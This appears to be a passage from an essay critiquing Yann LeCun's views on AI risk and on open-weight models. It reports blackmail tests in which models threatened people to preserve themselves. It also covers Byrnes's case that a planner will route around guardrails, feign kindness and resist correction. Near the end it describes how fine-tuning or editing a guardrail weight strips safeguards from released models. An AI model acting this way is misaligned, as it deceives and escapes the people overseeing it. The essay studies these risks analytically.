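Nobody built this behaviour in, which counts against LeCun's premise. He could answer that language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who threaten and bargain to protect themselves, and that a system trained mainly on video would pick up less of this. The blackmail tests can't show whether the models copied such behaviour or worked it out from their goals, but in either case they acquired a dangerous tendency that their makers hadn't intended.

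### Guardrails

LeCun had already conceded something close to this in 2024, when he said that "LLMs are not controllable" and that people who say so are right. His third premise concerns a different design, objective-driven AI, which would produce each answer or action by minimising an objective at the time of use. The objective would include guardrails, terms that penalise forbidden outcomes. One guardrail might require the system to obey humans, and another might require it not to obey them if that would hurt other humans. Fridman remarked that he had heard this somewhere before, and the two rules are close to Asimov's, which LeCun had called impractical in 2019. In an August 2025 LinkedIn post, LeCun again proposed hardwired guardrails and named submission to humans and empathy as the main ones.

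His fullest account of where such drives would go is a 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". It gives the machine an "intrinsic cost" module, which reduces the state of the world to a single number measuring the machine's discomfort. Low battery power and physical damage would raise the number, while new experiences, human company, praise and seeing happy people would lower it. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this would more likely produce a machine that tries to escape human control. Byrnes expects advanced AI to resemble LeCun's design, so he shares more of LeCun's assumptions than most critics do.

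Some of the proposed drives cause trouble directly. A robot that dislikes running out of power has a reason to secure its own supply in case people decide not to recharge it. A curious robot has a reason to get around anyone who might keep it from interesting things.

The friendly drives are harder to build than they sound. The paper doesn't explain how to do it, so Byrnes tries to fill in the details. Engineers could pay people to watch video from the robot and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are happy, someone is praising the robot or anyone is in pain. They could then train a network to predict a weighted average of the scores, freeze it and put it inside the cost module. But suppose the robot straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin, and they thank it constantly. The network could give this scene a nearly perfect score, because the people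 are happy, grateful and free of pain.

Engineers could add that case to the training data, but the planner will keep looking for others. A guardrail that catches 9,999 of every 10,000 harmful plans would do very well in a test, but a planner that considers a million harmful plans will find about 100 that the guardrail misses. If one of those does the job better than every safe plan, the planner will choose it. Byrnes points out that machine learning has no general way to make a network reliable on unfamiliar inputs that were selected because the network gets them wrong. LeCun's JEPA design might add another difficulty, since a guardrail that reads the encoder's output can't penalise a harm that the encoder has left out.

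The problem may still be soluble. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that might help. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since humans have brains similar to this design and are sometimes kind. But he wants researchers to find it before they build the rest of the system, whereas LeCun thinks they can work it out along the way.

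### Corrections and turbojets

When Fridman asked about unintended consequences, LeCun agreed that there would be some. He said that nobody would be able to prove mathematically that a system was safe, and that engineers would fix guardrails as they failed. He compared this to turbojets, which engineers made safe enough to carry a two-engine airliner halfway round the world by refining the designs over decades, without relying on a general principle. LeCun said that manufacturers such as General Electric had no separate group for turbojet safety, because a better engine is also a safer one. He called it "ridiculous" to think that getting AI slightly wrong would kill everyone.

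The comparison leaves out the regulators who have to certify each new engine and the investigators who examine crashes. It also depends on the fact that engineers can usually tell when an engine has failed and can still redesign it after even a terrible crash.

LeCun's best example of correcting an objective was Facebook. He said in 2019 that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his own point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that billions of people used. Both were right, because the company made the mistake and was able to fix it. However, its ranking software could not hide what it was doing or resist the change.

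Byrnes warns that a more capable system with no real kindness might still act kindly to win people's trust, then turn on them once the situation changed. Engineers who tested it beforehand would see no failure to correct.

The design in LeCun's position paper also makes correction harder. The paper says that the intrinsic cost module must be "immutable" and closed to outside modification, so that the machine's behaviour can't drift. Yet in 2019 he had said he hoped he and Russell agreed that objectives must be open to change. The makers could presumably install a new module in the next version, but a machine that plans to achieve its present objective has a reason to prevent that, just as the coffee robot has a reason to protect itself.

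Bengio suggested in 2019 that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell wouldn't accept the remaining risk. Their disagreement matters more if people have to take that risk repeatedly. If each new generation of AI carries an independent 0.1% chance of permanent disaster, the chance of getting through 100 generations is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. LeCun's argument about errors in long answers uses the same calculation. It assumes that nothing can correct an error, which is more reasonable for a permanent loss of control than for a mistake in an answer. LeCun would say that the risk falls with each generation as engineers learn. That is possible, provided the early failures are small and resemble the later ones.

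### Good AI against rogue AI

If a system went wrong anyway, LeCun expected other AI systems to stop it, in his words "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". His example was a Russian system built to manipulate American voters. He said it would never reach them, because everyone would have an AI assistant at least as smart, which would treat its messages as spam. In 2019 he said that a machine built only to neutralise an evil superintelligence would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

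"Always" is too strong, because a specialised program wins at chess under rules that limit what its opponent can do, while a rogue AI could choose where and how to attack. In the same list of replies, LeCun also pointed out that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. He meant that people could destroy a superintelligent machine, but the same reasoning implies that a clever defender can lose to a simpler attacker.

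The AI police would need good objectives too. Bengio took Russell to be worried that defensive robots would have weapons and could suffer from the same misalignment. LeCun answered that they would have authority only over other machines. He also proposed using equally powerful AI to set the objectives, much as some image generators learn from a second network that evaluates their output. Bengio, who helped invent that method, replied that such evaluators tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed one ends up producing the same thing repeatedly.

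Byrnes objects that researchers could learn how to build a capable, selfish AI before they learn how to build a friendly one, and might publish the method. There would then be many AI systems but no good ones to police the bad ones. LeCun expects some developers to succeed at making safe systems, which is plausible if making AI safe is as manageable as he thinks. But then the policing, which is supposed to be a backup for the guardrails, would itself depend on them.

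### Why people are afraid

LeCun also offered an explanation for why people believe in the danger. Fridman read out a joke of his in which an engineer invents the ballpoint pen. People online demand a ban because someone could write hate speech with it, and a pencil magnate calls for the government to license pen makers. LeCun told Fridman people had feared every major change. He said they once claimed train passengers wouldn't be able to breathe at more than 50 kilometres an hour, and newspapers blamed jazz and comic books for young people not wanting to work. He recommended the Pessimist Archive, a website that collects such stories. He also said many "doomers" hold their views because they don't think people are fundamentally good.

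Some of this may be true, but a person's motive for making an argument doesn't make it wrong. Russell's coffee robot does best by disabling the person whether or not Russell is afraid of new technology, and the example doesn't require anyone to be wicked. Judging arguments by motive would also count against LeCun, who worked for a company with billions of dollars invested in AI. The Pessimist Archive is also a selective sample, since it collects fears that now look silly, while people who warned about asbestos and leaded petrol were right.

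## Why LeCun defended open-weight models

LeCun's belief in openness owes much to his time at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, where he developed convolutional networks. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019 that around 1990 he and his colleagues had to write nearly all their own software, including an interpreter and a compiler for the programming language Lisp, and that AT&T's lawyers would never have let them release it. He thought this was one reason most computer scientists lost interest in neural networks around 1995. Anyone who wanted to try them had to start from scratch, and many made basic mistakes and gave up.

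AT&T also filed two patents on convolutional networks. When the company split up in 1996, its lawyers gave both to NCR, which sold cheque-reading machines that used the technology. Nobody at NCR knew what a convolutional network was. LeCun resumed work on the networks in 2002 and hoped NCR wouldn't notice. The patents expired in 2007. He told Fridman he didn't believe in patents of this kind, and that Facebook filed them only to defend itself.

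In 2019, LeCun defended openness mainly as a way to make faster progress. He said that no company knew how to build an assistant with common sense and that Facebook had no monopoly on good ideas, so building one would take the world's whole research community. By 2024 he was more concerned with political power.

### What "open" means

LeCun usually says "open source", but most of the models he has in mind are open-weight, meaning anyone may download, run and alter the trained parameters. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024 that also requires the training code and detailed information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable releases and finds none that meets the data requirement. Some models are fully open, including one that a Swiss public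 consortium released with its data and code.

Licences can also restrict what people do with the weights. Meta's Llama 2 licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and barred everyone from using the model to improve rival language models. The weights are enough to adapt a model, but they don't reveal its training data or let anyone retrain it from scratch.

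### Many assistants, like many newspapers

Shortly before the 2024 interview, Google's Gemini had generated images of Black soldiers in Nazi uniform, apparently because Google had overcorrected for bias in its training data. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a big company has to avoid offending many customers, and he didn't blame the engineers' politics. He argued that an unbiased assistant is impossible because "bias is in the eye of the beholder", so somebody will find a model biased however the company adjusts it.

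LeCun expected people to get nearly everything they read or look up through AI assistants, and he didn't want a few companies on the American west coast to supply them all. He wanted a variety of assistants for the same reason democracies want a free and varied press, so that citizens' information doesn't all come from one source. But only a few companies can afford to train a good base model, the general model that others adapt. If those companies release their base models, governments, businesses, charities and groups of citizens can fine-tune them by training them a little further on their own data.

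LeCun told Fridman that the concentration of power in proprietary AI was "a much bigger danger than everything else". He said the French government would not accept three American companies controlling what its citizens read. He also said a founder of the Indian company Infosys was paying for a version of Llama 2 that would work in all 22 of India's official languages. His third example was Senegal, which has few doctors, and where his former colleague Moustapha Cissé wanted models that could give people medical information in local languages.

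Fridman wondered whether voters on the left and right would each choose their own model and become more divided. LeCun replied that there would have to be some limits, as there are to free speech. This didn't really address the worry, because a varied press lets people read opposing views but doesn't make them do so.

His concern about dependence looks more justified now. At a United Nations event in June 2026, Sergio Gago of the software company Cloudera said that Europeans had just found they could not use Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to the UN transcript. A hospital or tax office that had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept running it.

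### Meta's reasons for giving models away

Fridman asked how Meta, which had bought hundreds of thousands of expensive chips, could make money from something it gave away. LeCun answered that Meta earned its money from services, through advertising or fees from businesses, such as a pizzeria paying for an assistant that takes orders on WhatsApp. He said Meta had to build the model for its own users anyway, so releasing it would not hurt Meta. Outsiders would improve it, and if one of them built something Meta's customers wanted, Meta could buy it. When Fridman pointed out that competitors could sell services based on the same model, LeCun said that Meta already had the customers.

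The argument works as long as Meta has little to gain from keeping a model to itself. Llama 4, whose weights Meta released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. That July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Its next major model, Muse Spark, was closed when it came out in 2026.

Meta has since partly returned to releasing open models. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller open model with 30 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). An open version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters followed in October, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as a model for coding and agents. According to Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing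 its closed course with conditions*, Meta gave it extra safety training and checked it against internal risk thresholds before releasing it. LeCun, who had left by then, was right that a company with Meta's business could afford to release a large model. But he also wanted to protect users from the decisions of a few companies, and they had still waited months for Meta to decide.

### Who makes the open models now

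Chinese companies have led in open-weight models in the meantime. In August 2026, eight of the ten models developers used most through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, were open-weight, and Mozilla counts seven of those eight as Chinese. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open and the American company Reflection's Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would be better than the best Western one.

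In November Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, estimated that open models were two to five months behind closed ones on some tests, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, beat Claude Fable 5 in one web-design test and cost $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5.

This furthers the wide access LeCun hoped for, but it is less clear that it produces the diversity he wanted. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen alone. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a report on an earlier Hugging Face study, says that most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters released between January and July were adapted from Chinese ones. It also says that 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads. That is still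 some 44,000 models, but many of them were built from the same few base models.

In 2024 Fridman complained that Gemini wouldn't discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. Many of today's adapted models are based on models from companies that have to obey Chinese censorship rules. Fine-tuning can undo some of the censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. LeCun could fairly cite this as a success, since nobody outside Google could have done the same to Gemini. But Perplexity knew which topics to look for. People who adapt a model are less likely to correct a slant they haven't noticed, especially if they can't see the training data.

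LeCun expected two or three base models to dominate, with one or two of them open, according to dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). Models built on so few bases could differ a good deal in their opinions and still share the base models' mistakes, just as newspapers with different opinions can repeat the same errors if they all take their foreign news from the same two agencies.

### The printing press

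Many people who want to restrict open models worry about misuse rather than bias. LeCun compared AI to the printing press, which he credited with the Enlightenment, science and democracy. He acknowledged that it also led to 200 years of religious conflict in Europe, but doubted that anyone today would call it a bad invention. He said that the Ottoman Empire had banned printing in Arabic for 200 years. He had assumed that its rulers wanted to protect religious dogma, until the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI told him that they also wanted to protect the calligraphers' trade. LeCun asked who would benefit from a ban on AI today.

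The history is less certain than he suggested. The historian Kathryn Schwartz argued in 2017 that the evidence for an Ottoman ban on printing is thin and comes largely from European writers repeating one another. The comparison also omits a difference between books and AI models. A reader can learn how to do something from a printed book, but the book can't answer questions when the reader gets stuck or carry out the work.

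### Biological weapons

Fridman raised the best-known case of this, whether a language model could help someone make a biological weapon. LeCun said studies increasingly showed that a model was no more help than a search engine and a library. He also argued that instructions were harder to carry out than to get. Even 50 experienced engineers with a precise description of a rocket engine would blow up a dozen before one worked, he said, and laboratory work is similarly hard to learn from text. He added that not even countries had used biological weapons, which is wrong, since the Japanese army spread plague in China during the Second World War.

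Two studies from January 2024 supported his first answer. RAND, an American research institute, had small teams spend seven weeks planning a fictional attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts found no statistically significant difference between the plans. OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written tasks, and let half of each group use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with the model among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, though groups of 25 are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

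Results for later models look different. In 2025 Anthropic gave people two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Each group had only about ten people, but Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help someone acquire such a weapon, and released it with stricter safeguards.

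Scale AI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published a larger trial in early 2026. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. LeCun's comparison with a search engine was therefore reasonable for the models of early 2024 but is wrong for later ones. He still said at the United Nations in June 2026 that language models "almost never" provide information that isn't in a textbook or library. Even if that is true, a novice may be unable to find or understand the right passage.

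His point about laboratory skill has held up better. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks, again with or without language models. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference of about one person. Those with the models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, but the data were compatible with anything from slightly worse performance to a 2.6-fold improvement.

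The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and current models are much more capable. If open models are only a few months behind, anyone can now download one at least as good as those the novices used.

### A release cannot be undone

In February 2023 Meta offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the weights online, and Meta couldn't take them back. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can fix a weakness or block a user, but a developer can do neither once others have the weights. The same permanence protects the hospital or tax office in LeCun's example from a supplier that changes its mind.

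Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on further training that reduced the largest Llama 2 chat model's refusals of harmful requests to about 1%. LeCun told Fridman that open systems of his own design could carry a minimum set of guardrails that everyone agreed on, to which each community would add its own. At the United Nations he said that such guardrails "cannot be jailbroken", because they are part of the system's objective. Suppose that the objective is

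C = C_task + λG,

where C_task measures how far the system is from completing its task, G is the penalty for harmful outcomes and λ is its weight. No prompt can change λ, so LeCun may be right about ordinary users. But someone who has downloaded the system can set λ to zero by editing one line of code, which is easier than retraining Llama 2.

A more promising approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model's training data. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents on hazardous biology from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model still lacked this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of such material, and it was no worse at unrelated tasks. But it could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt, and the method wouldn't suit a model meant for biologists.

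Defenders of open models also argue that critics should measure marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, older open models and the internet. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed this test in 2024 but found too little research to apply it to most kinds of misuse. OpenAI tried it in 2025, before releasing its open model gpt-oss, by training the model to be as dangerous in biology as it could. The result was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 and only slightly ahead of existing open models. Closed models aren't secure either. In the Scale AI trial, about 90% of the participants with language models said they had little difficulty getting hazardous information despite the safeguards.

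This is a good argument about a single release, but it can mislead when developers apply it repeatedly. If each new open model is 10% more helpful to an attacker than the one before, every release looks like a small step, yet after ten releases the models are about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as helpful as at the start.

LeCun's usual answer is that defenders will have AI too. Some evidence from computer security supports him. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that open-source AI had helped his team fight off an attack by AI agents in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*). Delangue's company depends on open models, but the example is real. Biological threats are harder to defend against, because a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, while a programmer can repair software in hours.

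### The United Nations speech

LeCun made his fullest public case for open-weight models since leaving Meta in a keynote at the United Nations in New York on 23 June 2026. He said that people had greatly overstated the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons. He called limiting access to AI "medieval obscurantism" and compared it to restricting the printing press in the 15th century. He now objected to companies in China, as well as those on the American west coast, controlling the world's information.

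He also had a proposal for reducing dependence on the companies that train base models. Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues at the AI Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes open-source AI, would have many countries and institutions train one model together. (Richardson (2026), in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*, identifies him as the alliance's chief science adviser.) Each partner would keep its data at home, train a copy of the model on it and share only the parameters. In the simplest method of this kind, a coordinator averages the K partners' parameters,

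w = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K) / K,

and sends the result back for another round. The finished model would be open for anyone to adapt. LeCun said he had tried to interest Meta's leaders in the idea but that it "didn't quite fly".

Tapestry would give more people a say in the base model, which releasing a finished one does not do. It wouldn't guarantee privacy, because language models can memorise passages from their training data and repeat them. The partners would also need enormous computing power. LeCun thought that together they could outperform the proprietary systems, and listed participants from Europe, the Gulf and Asia, along with chip companies such as Nvidia and AMD. But Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, pointed out that some 5 billion people live in countries that together have about 5% of the computing power for training AI.

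LeCun replied that many useful applications don't need the largest models. Researchers at Meta had given smart glasses to farmers in India, who could look at a crop and ask whether it was diseased or ready to harvest. He estimated that the models would have to become 20 to 100 times cheaper to run before most farmers could use them.
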